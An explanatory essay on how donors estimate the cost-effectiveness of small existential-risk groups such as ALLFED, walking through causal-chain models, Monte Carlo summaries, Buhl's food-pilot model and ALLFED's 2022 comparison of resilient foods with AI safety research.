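# Estimating the cost-effectiveness of small existential-risk organisations, and what the value of information adds

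## What is being estimated when a small existential-risk group is called cost-effective?

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a collapse or other outcome that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Some small non-profits, funded by grants and donations, try to lower this risk, mostly through research. The usual measure for donors comparing these groups is how much a grant reduces the probability of an existential catastrophe, divided by what the grant costs. To call a group cost-effective is to claim that this ratio is high.

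Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) gave the definition that most later writers quote. On this definition, an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the drastic and permanent loss of its potential. Extinction is one of four classes in his scheme. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and never recovers; reaches maturity in a form that is bad beyond repair; or reaches a good form and later ruins it. Toby Ord's shorter version, which the forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents alongside Bostrom's, separates the event from its probability. It defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of that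 destruction.

Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses whether the term should mean a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. The choice can change an estimate. A nuclear winter that starves most of the world's people is an existential catastrophe under the first definition only if humanity never recovers, but under the second it may be one if it makes recovery much less likely, even if humanity later recovers. Under either definition, an evaluator who knows how many deaths a food-resilience group would prevent must still estimate how much existential risk it removes.

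Bostrom's arithmetic shows why anyone would pay for a minute reduction in existential risk. He supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which allows at least 10^16 future lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. This figure assumes that a life that would otherwise never begin counts as much as one already under way, which is disputed. An estimate of risk reduction per dollar does not need that assumption. Two donors may therefore agree on how much a grant reduces the risk but disagree entirely about what that reduction is worth, and so about the most they would pay for it.

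### What the groups do, and on what money

ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, works on how people could eat if a nuclear winter, an extreme pandemic or a loss of infrastructure stopped ordinary farming and industry. It does research, plans pilot projects and advises governments. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (JuanGarcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen papers from that year, on subjects from seaweed farming to converting a household oven into a wood-burning stove, along with an assessment of Singapore's exposure to global food shocks.

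ProPublica's *Allfed Institute*, a page of American tax filings, lists expenses of $1,016,087 for 2024. ALLFED then lost much of its main funder's support and halved its budget in 2025. This suggests that it now spends about half a million dollars a year, or somewhat more if the 2024 filing left out money that still passed through its former fiscal sponsor (an established charity that handles funds for a smaller one).

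Global Shield mainly advises governments. In September 2024 it brought members of the US Congress together with staff from the emergency agency FEMA and the research organisation RAND to discuss how to carry out a law on managing global catastrophic risk. Founders Pledge, which evaluates charities for donors, describes a grant of $550,000 that filled an urgent gap and let the team launch. The grant indicates the scale of the organisation's funding, though it is not an annual budget.

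The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, is a good deal larger. MIRI reports in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* that it raised about $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a goal of $6 million.

What these groups produce is often easy to count. Seth Baum's *2024 Annual Report* records that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute advised 23 people that year, made 16 introductions and had three fellows. These numbers don't measure risk, and there can be many steps between such outputs and a change in risk. According to the Center on Long-term Risk's *Trustees’ report* (2024), the centre's researchers identify ways in which AI systems might come into catastrophic conflict and evaluate possible remedies, so that advocates can press for the best of them in AI development. Someone has to advocate for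 those remedies, and a developer has to listen, before the research changes the probability of catastrophe.

### The units

A microprobability is a probability of one in a million. Some writers call it a "microdoom" when the event is the end of the world. A basis point, a term from finance, is one hundredth of a percentage point, or one in 10,000. A basis point is therefore 100 microprobabilities, and $2 million per microprobability equals $200 million per basis point.

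| Fall in probability | As a fraction | In microprobabilities | Cost at $2 million per microprobability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One microprobability | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | $2 million |
| One basis point | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $200 million |
| One percentage point | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $20 billion |

The bottom row is pure multiplication. No small group could absorb $20 billion, and the price would not hold if it tried.

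These are absolute changes. Bostrom describes estimates of 10 to 20% for total existential risk this century as fairly typical among people who have studied the matter, though he adds that they rest heavily on subjective judgement. If the risk is 10%, a reduction of one basis point lowers it to 9.99%. The phrase "cuts the risk by 1%" is ambiguous because it could mean 1% of the 10% risk, which is ten basis points, or one percentage point, which is a hundred. An estimate also needs a stated period, since reducing the risk over the next decade may only postpone it.

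### Expected value, counterfactuals and margins

Most grants of this kind will probably change nothing, and a few might change a great deal. Evaluators therefore use expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why isn’t there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* estimated it for a campaign to regulate the training of advanced AI. The commenter gave the law a 4% chance of passing and assumed that passing it would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. Multiplying the two gives an expected risk reduction of 0.04 percentage points, which is four basis points or 400 microprobabilities.

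The same commenter called the estimate terrible and noted that a badly made law might do harm, perhaps five points' worth. If one in six passed laws did that much harm, the expected benefit would be zero.

The effect of a grant is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). If a donor pays $80,000 for a study that a foundation was about to fund, the study would have appeared anyway, so the donor has in effect paid for whatever the foundation does with the $80,000 it kept. Another participant in the forum discussion guessed that at least the top fifth of groups in this field would find funding regardless. If so, a gift to an excellent group may achieve less than the group's quality suggests.

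ALLFED's recent history suggests the opposite, at least in its own case. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, its co-founder David Denkenberger explained that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had shifted its priorities toward AI safety, and asked for $800,000 during 2025 to avoid halving the group's budget. The group had to make the cut anyway. Other funders could have stepped in but did not give enough to prevent this, which is decent evidence that extra money would have changed what the group did. This evidence does not show whether the change would have affected existential risk.

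Counterfactual estimates can count the same impact more than once when several parties are indispensable. If a research group designs an emergency plan and a ministry carries it out, each can truthfully claim that nothing would have happened without it, and the two claims add up to twice the real effect. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, points to Shapley values as the remedy. This method from game theory averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. In the example, each gets half the credit. Nobody can observe all those alternative histories, so NunoSempere proposes a rough substitute, which is to scale an estimate down according to the number of people or steps the result required.

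Average cost-effectiveness is a group's total effect divided by its total spending. Marginal cost-effectiveness is what the next dollar achieves, and a donor deciding on a gift needs the marginal figure. For example, ALLFED submitted 16 papers in 2024 on filed expenses of about $1 million, or roughly $64,000 a paper if all its spending, including policy work, is charged to the papers. But JuanGarcia and colleagues price an additional student paper at $30,000 and an additional line of research, with about one full-time researcher, at $80,000. The next piece of work may be cheaper than the average because the group already pays for its management, or more expensive because it did its best projects first.

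Evaluators often have only an average to go on. The commenter who costed the AI law also estimated the value of a year's research by a trainee from MATS, a programme for new AI safety researchers. The commenter guessed the total value of the field's achievements, divided it by 3,000 person-years of work, and credited the trainee with one average year, which came to between one and two microprobabilities. This is a marginal estimate only if the trainee resembles the average past researcher, but the commenter thought that a few people account for most of the value of research.

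### Why nobody can observe the effect

The effect of a charity that distributes malaria nets is much easier to estimate. Malaria kills people every year in places that researchers can visit, so they can supply nets to some villages earlier than to others and count the deaths in both. Participants in the forum discussion cited the Against Malaria Foundation, a net charity, as an organisation whose effect an evaluator can express in lives saved. One participant still thought that even GiveWell, the best-known evaluator of health charities, falls well short of an ideal standard, and that estimates for existential risk are many orders of magnitude harder.

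The estimate is difficult partly because the event is rare or has never happened. Humanity has survived natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which is good evidence that they are unlikely to cause its extinction in the next hundred. Bostrom points out that no comparable record exists for engineered pathogens or machine intelligence. Trial and error will not supply one either, since, as LessWrong's *Existential risk* observes, nobody survives an extinction to learn from it. Even the record of survival is weaker evidence than it appears, because any species able to look back on its past will find that it has not died out, however great the danger was.

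The change is also far too small to detect, even in a hypothetical randomised trial on whole worlds, some with the group and some without it. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial with a good chance of detecting a difference *d* from a baseline probability *p* needs about 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² subjects in each arm. For a health measure that cuts a death rate from 2% to 1.5%, that is about 12,500 people in each arm, which a research team can recruit. Detecting a fall in existential risk from 10% to 9.99% would take about 144 million worlds in each arm, and detecting a fall of one microprobability (one in a million) from the same baseline would take about 1.4 trillion.

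There is only one world, so there is no control group. If the century ends safely, that outcome will be about equally consistent with a group having been useful or useless. NunoSempere considers the nearest substitutes for a control group and finds them of little help. Researchers could in principle run a trial on an intermediate result, such as whether legislatures pass laws against catastrophic risks, but most interventions in the field offer too few cases. Fellowships are more promising, because an evaluator could compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. That comparison would show how the fellowship affected careers, but not how those careers affected the risk.

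Even the baseline risk is a matter of judgement, and very small estimates are especially unreliable. Bostrom observes that when an analysis puts a risk very low, most of the danger may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose a study puts the probability of some disaster at one in a billion, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, in which case the probability is one in 10,000. The overall probability is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the study is flawed.

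In the forum discussion, a participant who works on the early detection of pandemics objected that projects have earlier steps which do give feedback, such as how well a laboratory can pick out known pathogens in genetic sequencing data, or whether it can find a new one. The reply was that several unmeasured quantities separate such a result from existential risk, including the chance that better detection would catch a threat others would have missed, how much good an early warning would do, and the size of the risk from pandemics. Both points are right. A donor can learn from the early steps whether a group is competent and whether its methods work, which helps a good deal when comparing two groups in the same narrow field. But the figure per basis point still depends on the later steps, where the evaluator has to rely on belief instead of measurement.

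A cost-effectiveness estimate also depends on which effects it includes. A group may lower risk directly, as when it writes an emergency food plan, a government adopts the plan, and civilisation survives a nuclear war that would otherwise have ended it. It may also produce findings that improve later decisions. ALLFED, for example, would like $100,000 to test crops in growth chambers under nuclear winter conditions. The experiments would not feed anyone directly, but if crops that did well in computer simulations die in the chambers, governments and donors can move their money to seaweed or industrial food before they have spent much on the wrong preparations. The value of information is the expected gain from having such findings before making a decision. Some evaluators include it in a group's risk reduction and others leave it out, so two people who agree on every fact about a group can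 still arrive at different costs per basis point.

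## How does a model get from a budget to a change in existential risk?

Evaluators who want a cost per basis point usually start by describing how a group's money could reduce existential risk: a catastrophe happens and could become permanent, someone uses the group's work, and the work makes recovery more likely. In a causal-chain model, they assign a number to each step and multiply the numbers to get the expected reduction in existential risk.

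### The chain, step by step

Take an invented group that spends $1 million a year on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. It tests crops under harsh conditions and writes emergency plans that governments could follow. An evaluator might describe the effect of one year's work like this:

| Step | Value | Running product, in microprobabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe of the relevant kind happens this century | 5% | 50,000 |
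| The catastrophe becomes existential | 2% | 1,000 |
| Someone uses the group's work | 5% | 50 |
| Proportion by which the work, if used, lowers the existential risk | 2% | 1 |
| Share of the benefit that would not have happened anyway | 50% | 0.5 |

The probability of the catastrophe and the probability that it becomes existential describe the world without the group. Together they give a risk of 0.1%, or 1,000 microprobabilities, which is the most the group could remove. The other three numbers describe the group's influence, and together they reduce that figure by a factor of 2,000. One year's work therefore removes 0.5 microprobabilities for $1 million, which is $2 million per microprobability or $200 million per basis point. This estimate of the group's direct effect leaves out any benefit the experiments might have for later spending decisions.

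In symbols, the reduction is *P*(*C*) × *P*(*X* | *C*) × *P*(*U* | *X*) × *r* × *k*. *C* is the catastrophe, *X* is a catastrophe that would become existential without help, *U* is the use of the group's work, *r* is the proportional reduction and *k* is the counterfactual share. The vertical bar means "given". Because *r* is proportional, using the work in the example lowers the chance that the catastrophe becomes existential from 2% to 1.96%, not to zero.

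*U* must be estimated only for catastrophes that would otherwise become existential, because work that would be used in milder ones may not be used in these. A government might well follow an emergency food plan after a moderate disaster, but after one severe enough to threaten existential catastrophe, there may be no working government to follow it. *Resilience to nuclear and volcanic winter*, by CEARCH, a research group that looks for promising causes for donors, argues that new food sources would decide whether people starve only if trade had largely broken down or the cooling were extreme, and that such conditions would also make it hard to build the factories. Suppose the invented group's work would be used in 5% of all catastrophes, but in only 1% of those that would otherwise become existential. The correct factor is then 1%, and the cost rises from $200 million to $1 billion per basis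 point.

The chain can also leave out the effect of time. A plan the group writes this year may be outdated or forgotten by the time a catastrophe comes in, say, 2070, so the 5% chance of use has to include the chance that the plan is still usable then. CEARCH accounts for this with a separate factor in an earlier study of resilient foods. These are foods, such as seaweed or sugar from plant fibre, that people could still produce after ordinary farming fails. CEARCH costed a pilot study of one such food at $23 million and assumed that its benefits would last the equivalent of 17 years.

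The rest of CEARCH's model estimates cost-effectiveness without estimating existential risk. It puts the burden of an abrupt fall in sunlight at 98 billion DALYs (a DALY is a year of healthy life lost to death or illness) and the annual probability of such an event at 0.025%. It assumes that the pilot study would reduce the burden by 0.66%, and that 87% of the burden could still be reduced once the study is complete. Multiplying these figures by 17 years and dividing by the cost gives about 10,000 DALYs averted per $100,000. CEARCH deliberately ignores any long-term benefit of preventing the famine, so an evaluator who wanted a result in basis points of existential risk would have to add an estimate of how likely the famine is to cause permanent collapse.

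### Where the numbers come from

Some links do have evidence behind them. Researchers usually estimate an annual probability of nuclear war and extend it over the century. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* collects published estimates and finds that they typically put the annual chance of some kind of nuclear war between 0.25% and 2.5%, which it extrapolates to a 20 to 80% chance this century. Luisa Rodriguez combined historical evidence, expert views and forecasts to estimate an annual chance of 1.1% for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. These figures vary much less than estimates of what would follow a war.

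Smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a nuclear winter, but researchers disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. Rodriguez's series for the research organisation Rethink Priorities first put the chance that a US-Russian exchange would cause a severe nuclear winter at just under 1%. Corrections later raised the expected smoke from 20 to 30 million tonnes, which increased the probability to about 11% because much more of the distribution now passed the 50-million-tonne threshold for a severe winter. In a model that multiplies the probabilities in a causal chain, an elevenfold increase in one of them cuts the estimated cost of a given reduction in risk to one eleventh.

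When sources disagree widely, the choice of how to combine them is itself an assumption. CEARCH had three estimates for the chance that a large nuclear war causes a nuclear winter: 60%, about 9% and about 0.04%. It used roughly 20%, close to their simple average. Vasco Grilo objected in the comments that the lowest estimate barely affects a simple average. He proposed the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.6% and cuts the cost-effectiveness by more than four fifths. CEARCH's analyst replied that using a figure that low would be overconfident when some experts consider nuclear winter almost inevitable after a large war.

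Grilo can cite forecasting data in which methods that respond to very low forecasts have done better than the simple average. But if a donor thinks each of the three sources is equally likely to have the right model of the climate, the simple average gives the expected value. There are only three estimates, two of them CEARCH's own, so it is unclear which method is better here.

### Replacing points with distributions

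Every factor in the model is uncertain. If an evaluator puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, for example, 1.5% and 17% might be almost as credible. Monte Carlo simulation carries this uncertainty through to the result. The evaluator gives each factor a distribution of possible values, and a computer draws one value at random from each distribution, multiplies the values and records the product. Repeating this several thousand times shows how widely the result could vary.

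For the invented group, suppose the evaluator keeps the counterfactual share at 50% and gives each of the other four factors a lognormal distribution, with the original number as its median. A lognormal quantity is one whose logarithm follows a bell curve, so it is never negative and is as likely to exceed twice its median as to fall below half of it. Suppose also that each logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.75, which puts 90% of draws within a factor of about 3.4 of the median.

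One round might draw 10%, 4%, 10% and 4%. The group then reduces existential risk by 8 microprobabilities, at $12.5 million per basis point. The next round might draw 3%, 1%, 3% and 1%, which gives a reduction of 0.045 microprobabilities at about $2.2 billion per basis point. The second cost is nearly 180 times the first, even though none of the eight draws is unusual.

In this case the answer also has an exact formula. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and because the factors are independent, the variances of those logarithms add up to 4 × 0.75² = 2.25, which gives a log standard deviation of 1.5. The cost per basis point is then lognormal with a median of $200 million and a 70% interval from about $42 million to $950 million. Simulation becomes useful when the factors aren't lognormal or depend on one another. Dependence usually makes the true spread wider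 than it would be if the factors were independent, because errors in the same direction compound. For example, an evaluator who overrates the chance that governments will use a plan may also overrate the plan's effect.

### Mean cost, median cost and mean effectiveness

The simulation produces thousands of costs, but a donor usually wants one. The choice of summary matters a great deal:

| Summary of the same simulation | Cost per basis point |
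|---|---|
| Mean cost | about $616 million |
| Median cost | $200 million |
| Cost implied by mean effectiveness | about $65 million |

The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the log standard deviation. With σ = 1.5 the multiplier is about 3.08, so the mean cost is $616 million per basis point. Risk reduction per dollar is the inverse of the cost, so it is also lognormal with the same σ, and its mean is also 3.08 times its median. For a $1 million grant, the median reduction is 0.5 microprobabilities and the mean is 1.54, which implies a cost of $65 million per basis point. *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* (EdoArad, 2023) derives the ratio between the two cost figures, which is exp(σ²), or about 9.5 here, and grows quickly with uncertainty.

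A donor who maximises expected value should use the $65 million. The donor has a fixed sum to give and wants the largest expected fall in risk, which equals that sum multiplied by the mean reduction per dollar. The mean cost would matter to someone who had promised to buy a whole basis point of risk reduction at any price, which no donor has done.

Suppose, as a simpler case, that a $1 million grant is equally likely to remove 1 microprobability of risk or 0.01. The cost per microprobability is then either $1 million or $100 million, with a mean of $50.5 million. A donor who made a hundred independent grants like this would spend $100 million and expect to remove 50.5 microprobabilities, at about $2 million each. The mean cost is about 25 times too high because it gives most weight to the grants that achieve almost nothing. A commenter on EdoArad's post pointed out that the mean cost would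 be undefined if a grant could achieve exactly nothing. The mean effect would still be defined.

The median describes the typical case fairly well, but it doesn't show how much of the expected value comes from the best rounds. In the lognormal example, the best tenth of the rounds accounts for about 59% of the expected risk reduction. CEARCH found the same pattern when it ran its own model through 3,000 rounds, where a minority of very favourable rounds produced the high average. Its central estimate made the food pilot 14 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, but the simulation gave a 53% chance that the pilot was less cost-effective than those charities.

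Relying on the mean can make a group look better because the evaluator knows less about it. If the median stays at $200 million but σ rises from 1.5 to 2, the cost implied by mean effectiveness falls from $65 million to $27 million, so the group looks more than twice as cost-effective. The calculation is correct, but the improvement comes entirely from the upper tail, where evidence is thinnest and a carelessly chosen distribution causes the largest errors.

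Whether adding distributions changes the expected effect depends on what the original point estimates meant. If 5% was the evaluator's median for the chance of catastrophe, then a distribution around it raises the mean. But someone who says "I think there is a 5% chance" has normally already averaged over the cases in which the danger is greater or smaller, so 5% is the mean. When the factors are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, so adding distributions around those means changes the spread but not the expected effect. CEARCH mostly chose distributions whose means matched its point estimates. The invented group's five numbers are also means, so its direct effect stays at 0.5 microprobabilities a year, or $200 million per basis point. The $65 million figure applies only if the evaluator meant the five numbers as medians.

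Uncertain costs also complicate the estimate. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE ratios under second-order uncertainty*, compared two ways of summarising the cost-effectiveness of medical treatments. They concluded that analysts should divide the mean cost by the mean effect, because averaging the ratios is inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices. Averaging effect over cost can also mislead. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of costing $100 million and raising existential risk by 1 microprobability, and a 10% chance of costing $1 million and lowering it by 2. On average, the project raises the risk by 0.7 microprobabilities. Yet its average ratio of benefit to cost is positive, because the cheap success lowers the risk by far more per dollar than the expensive failure raises it.

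Stan Pinsent offered an apparent counterexample in the discussion under EdoArad's post. A donor with $100 can buy malaria nets from a charity that charges $1 per net, or from one whose price is equally likely to turn out to be $0.50 or $1.50. Both charities have the same average price, but the uncertain one delivers about 133 nets on average, since the donor gets either 200 or about 67. The disagreement goes away once cost is measured as total spending. The donor spends exactly $100 in either case, so the right measure is the mean number of nets divided by $100. A funder who commits to finishing a project whatever it costs does not know the total, and should divide the mean effect by the mean cost.

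### Buhl's model of food pilots

Marie Davidsen Buhl published a chain of this kind in Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, a quick study of whether to test, before any nuclear winter, ways to expand food production rapidly. She considered a series of increasingly large pilots, with greenhouses, seaweed and protein extracted from leaves as the most promising candidates. According to Rethink Priorities' *Scalable longtermist projects*, the study was one of 13 that junior researchers carried out in the autumn of 2022, spending 10 to 15 hours on each, to help their team choose which new organisations to support.

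Buhl spent about 10 hours on research and writing, and a further 5 to 10 hours on revisions after ALLFED staff had commented. She had no background in natural science and had not worked on the collapse of civilisation before. Her inputs were:

| Input | Value | Source | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the pilots | $10 million to $100 million | Quick guess, roughly in line with ALLFED's cost figures | 10 |
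| Major nuclear war this century | 5% to 26% | Toby Ord for the low end, Rodriguez's annual 0.38% for the high end | 5 |
| Nuclear winter after such a war | 11% | Same figure as Rodriguez's revised estimate | Single value |
| Existential catastrophe after a full-scale nuclear war | 0.12% to 2% | Buhl's estimate | 17 |
| Pilots lead governments or philanthropists to have strong food plans | 15% to 60% | Intuition | 4 |
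| Proportion of the risk from nuclear winter that such plans remove | 5% to 30% | Intuition | 6 |

The high figure for nuclear war comes from extending 0.38% a year over 78 years. Buhl warns that this is probably too high because it assumes that no other existential catastrophe comes first. The 0.12 to 2% range already includes the chance that a war causes nuclear winter. If that chance is 11%, the range implies that roughly 1 to 18% of nuclear winters become existential catastrophes. Buhl estimates the overall existential risk from nuclear war this century at 0.18%, or 1,800 microprobabilities, which she checked against Ord's estimate of about 0.1%. She has no separate counterfactual factor. The 5 to 30% already allows for the chance that strong food plans would have appeared anyway, so multiplying by another factor would count that chance twice.

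Buhl's result was about $260 million per basis point, with a 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, which was below the $500 million that her team then used as a rough funding bar. She gave the figure only limited weight, though, and based her mildly favourable view of the project more on its several plausible routes to impact and its low risk of harm. She estimated that ALLFED's own models, including the one in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022), are about a hundred times as optimistic.

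The interval spans a factor of more than 1,200, and the ranges in the table explain only part of that. If each were the 70% interval of an independent lognormal distribution, the result would span a factor of about 100. On that assumption, the chance that a nuclear war becomes existential contributes about 38% of the variance in the logarithm of the result, and the cost of the pilots contributes another 25%. The cost's share is large for something a project manager could investigate, and it reflects how loosely Buhl defined the project (roughly as many pilots as necessary). The two intuitive inputs together contribute about a quarter, but this is weak evidence of how well anyone knows them, because Buhl chose their ranges by intuition too.

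The remaining width probably comes from how the model handles values near zero. Buhl used Guesstimate, a web tool that draws new random values each time the user refreshes the page. Her result changed so much between refreshes that she took the median of 11, leaving out any that gave a negative result. Every input is a cost, a probability or a proportion, none of which can be negative, so at least one distribution must have allowed values below zero.

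Draws of the effect just above zero are also a problem, because dividing by them produces enormous costs. Wakker and Klaassen (1995) described this in health economics. When the effect in the denominator can come close to zero, the average ratio of cost to effect may never converge, however many observations an analyst collects. Discarding the negative results does not solve this, because it removes the refreshes dominated by huge negative costs and keeps those dominated by huge positive ones. If anything, this makes the pilots look more expensive.

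Buhl's headline figure therefore probably understates the cost-effectiveness that her own inputs imply. Guesstimate displays the mean of the simulated values, so $260 million is most likely the median of 11 mean costs per basis point, and the mean cost per basis point is the wrong summary for a donor who maximises expected value. A rough check is to divide the average cost by the average effect. The midpoint of the cost range is $55 million. Multiplying 0.18% by the midpoints of the two intuitive ranges (37.5% and 17.5%) gives a reduction of about 1.2 basis points, or roughly $47 million per basis point, less than a fifth of the published figure. The check has all the weaknesses of the inputs, but it shows that the choice of summary can matter as much as a large dispute about nuclear war.

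The model also leaves out some ways the pilots could help or do harm. It covers nuclear winter but not crop disease or volcanic eruptions, and it excludes the skills and credibility the researchers would gain. Buhl thought these omissions made her estimate slightly too pessimistic. She also discussed moral hazard, the possibility that governments with good food plans would try less hard to avoid nuclear war, but the model has no input for it. Multiplying only probabilities and positive proportions cannot produce a negative estimate, so the evaluator has to add a separate term for harm if the model is to allow for a harmful result.

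The model only partly accounts for what people would learn from the pilots. Buhl expects the pilots to reveal bottlenecks that later work could fix, and so to improve governments' food plans. The model includes that benefit in its estimates that strong plans have a 15 to 60% chance of resulting and would remove 5 to 30% of the risk. She also says the evidence could help philanthropists decide what to fund, but the model has no separate input for the value of information. The $260 million therefore leaves out any gain from funders moving money to other causes after seeing the results.

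## What do the models of one group, ALLFED, show, and how have outsiders judged them?

Buhl thought ALLFED's own models of resilient foods were about a hundred times as optimistic as hers. Few small groups in this field have such detailed models of their effect on the long-term future. David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg, Ross Tieman and Joshua Pearce published the main model in a peer-reviewed journal in 2022. It compares resilient foods with research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task at least as well as people.

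Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, and one of the paper's later reviewers counted three of the four authors as associated with the group. The paper acknowledges that ALLFED could therefore gain from a favourable result.

### From lost harvests to a worse future

The model starts with a shock to the world's harvests. People starve and civilisation may collapse. Civilisation might then fail to recover, because earlier generations have used up the accessible fuels and minerals, or because the climate is no longer as stable as it has been for the past 10,000 years. A natural disaster could later kill the survivors.

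Denkenberger and colleagues add two ways a catastrophe could cause lasting harm without a permanent collapse. The trauma could make other disasters more likely, such as a global totalitarian state. It could also leave people with worse values, which a powerful AI might then lock in.

Because the harm can take so many forms, the model estimates what percentage of humanity's long-term potential a catastrophe would destroy on average, rather than the probability of extinction. In expected value, losing 1% of that potential is as bad as a one-percentage-point chance of losing all of it, so the results can be converted into basis points. However, they include partial losses, which a stricter definition of existential catastrophe would exclude.

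The model covers two kinds of shock. One is a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, with enough smoke to block the sun for five to ten years. The paper cites an estimate that about 90% of the people who survived the war itself would then starve, assuming roughly half a year of stored food, continued trade, and no aid or migration. The other shock is a loss of about a tenth of the world's food production, for instance through a regional nuclear war, a crop disease or bad weather on several continents at once.

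### Two sets of inputs

The paper runs the same model with two sets of numbers. Denkenberger chose the inputs for the survey version, taking several of the most important ones from a questionnaire that ALLFED sent to 32 researchers on global catastrophic risk. Eight of them answered. Four of the eight were affiliates of ALLFED, and two were authors of the paper. Sandberg supplied the inputs for the other version himself. The averages are:

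| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost after such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Annual chance of a 10% food shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-term potential lost after a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 30% |
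| Years for which preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |

The chain works much like the invented group's. In the survey version, preparing for nuclear war saves 0.6% × 42% × 30%, or about 0.08% of humanity's potential a year, and preparing for shortfalls saves 3% × 13% × 30%, or about 0.12%. The sum is close to the paper's figure of 0.2% for being ready a year sooner. Over 20 years, it comes to nearly 4% of humanity's potential for $80 million, or roughly $200,000 per basis point. Sandberg's numbers give about $750,000. At $200 million per basis point, the invented group looks hundreds of times less cost-effective.

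The model also reduces the estimated benefit to account for moral hazard. Studies of nuclear winter probably helped persuade the superpowers to cut their arsenals, so a plan for feeding people might weaken that restraint. The paper estimates that the prospect of nuclear winter made war look about ten times as deadly, but shrank arsenals by only about a fifth and the likely damage by perhaps a tenth. From this, it puts the loss from moral hazard at about 1% of the benefit of food plans. The survey version uses 4% for nuclear war and Sandberg's uses 0.4%, but neither figure changes the result much.

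Two disagreements account for the hundredfold gap between Buhl's estimate and the survey version. Buhl's figures imply that about 1% of full-scale nuclear wars become existential catastrophes, whereas the average loss of potential in the survey is 42%. She also expected the pilots to remove about 7% of the danger, compared with 30% in the survey. The two estimates hardly differ on the cost of the programme or the chance of nuclear war while the programme matters.

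There is good reason to distrust the 42%. In a forum post, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, Denkenberger reported an earlier round of the survey, in which seven of the 31 researchers he asked had answered, with an average of 17%. One extra answer, even of 100%, could not have raised that average to 42%, so either some people changed their minds or different people replied. An input that can more than double between two small surveys is not a firm basis for a ranking. The paper does cite an estimate of the loss by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, of 30%, which is nearer to the survey's figure than to Sandberg's.

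The 13% for a food shortfall is harder to accept. Shortfalls account for more than half of the benefit in the survey version, but Sandberg's estimate of how much of humanity's potential one would destroy is about 1/400 of the survey's. Denkenberger's forum post gives the example of 1816, when a volcanic eruption caused a "year without a summer". Civilisation survived. That is only one case, and a more tightly connected world might cope worse, but it fits Sandberg's estimate better than the survey's.

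The survey version is also hard to reconcile with the AI half of the paper's model. Its averages imply that, without preparation, food catastrophes would destroy about 13% of humanity's potential within 20 years, while the AI half puts total existential risk at 16% over a century. Food shocks would then account for most existential risk, although the paper describes AGI as the more important risk. Sandberg's numbers avoid this problem, since they imply a loss of under 3% over 75 years.

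### The comparison with AI safety

The authors chose AI safety for comparison because many people who work on existential risk consider AI the greatest danger. To estimate what one more researcher would achieve, they adapted a model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey.

The model puts the expected loss from AI at a little over 5% of humanity's potential. It assumes about 500 researchers will be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would prevent another 3% of the bad outcomes. If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, the first of the extra 500 researchers achieves about 1.4 times (1/ln 2) as much as the average one. The model then multiplies by 2.3, because a new researcher draws others into the field, and divides by $6 million, the cost of a career. Multiplying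 the averages gives about $57 million per basis point.

The comparison is with AI safety after people have spent $3 billion on it, the cost of 500 careers at $6 million each. A donor who puts the danger from AI at 20% instead of 5% should rate AI safety as about four times as cost-effective as the model does.

The 2022 paper reports how many times as cost-effective resilient foods are as AI safety, and how confident the model is that foods come out ahead:

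| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey version: ratio | Survey version: confidence | Sandberg's version: ratio | Sandberg's version: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average over the whole programme | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

Different percentages circulate because the abstract changed between the preprint and the published article by Denkenberger and colleagues. For the survey version, the preprint's abstract gives 86% for the 100 millionth dollar and 99% for the next dollar, while the published abstract gives 84% and 98%. For Sandberg's version, the preprint's abstract gives 95% and 99%, and the published one gives 93% and 99%. The published figures are the ones to use because they match the results in the body of the preprint. The numbers in the preprint's abstract are probably from an earlier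 run.

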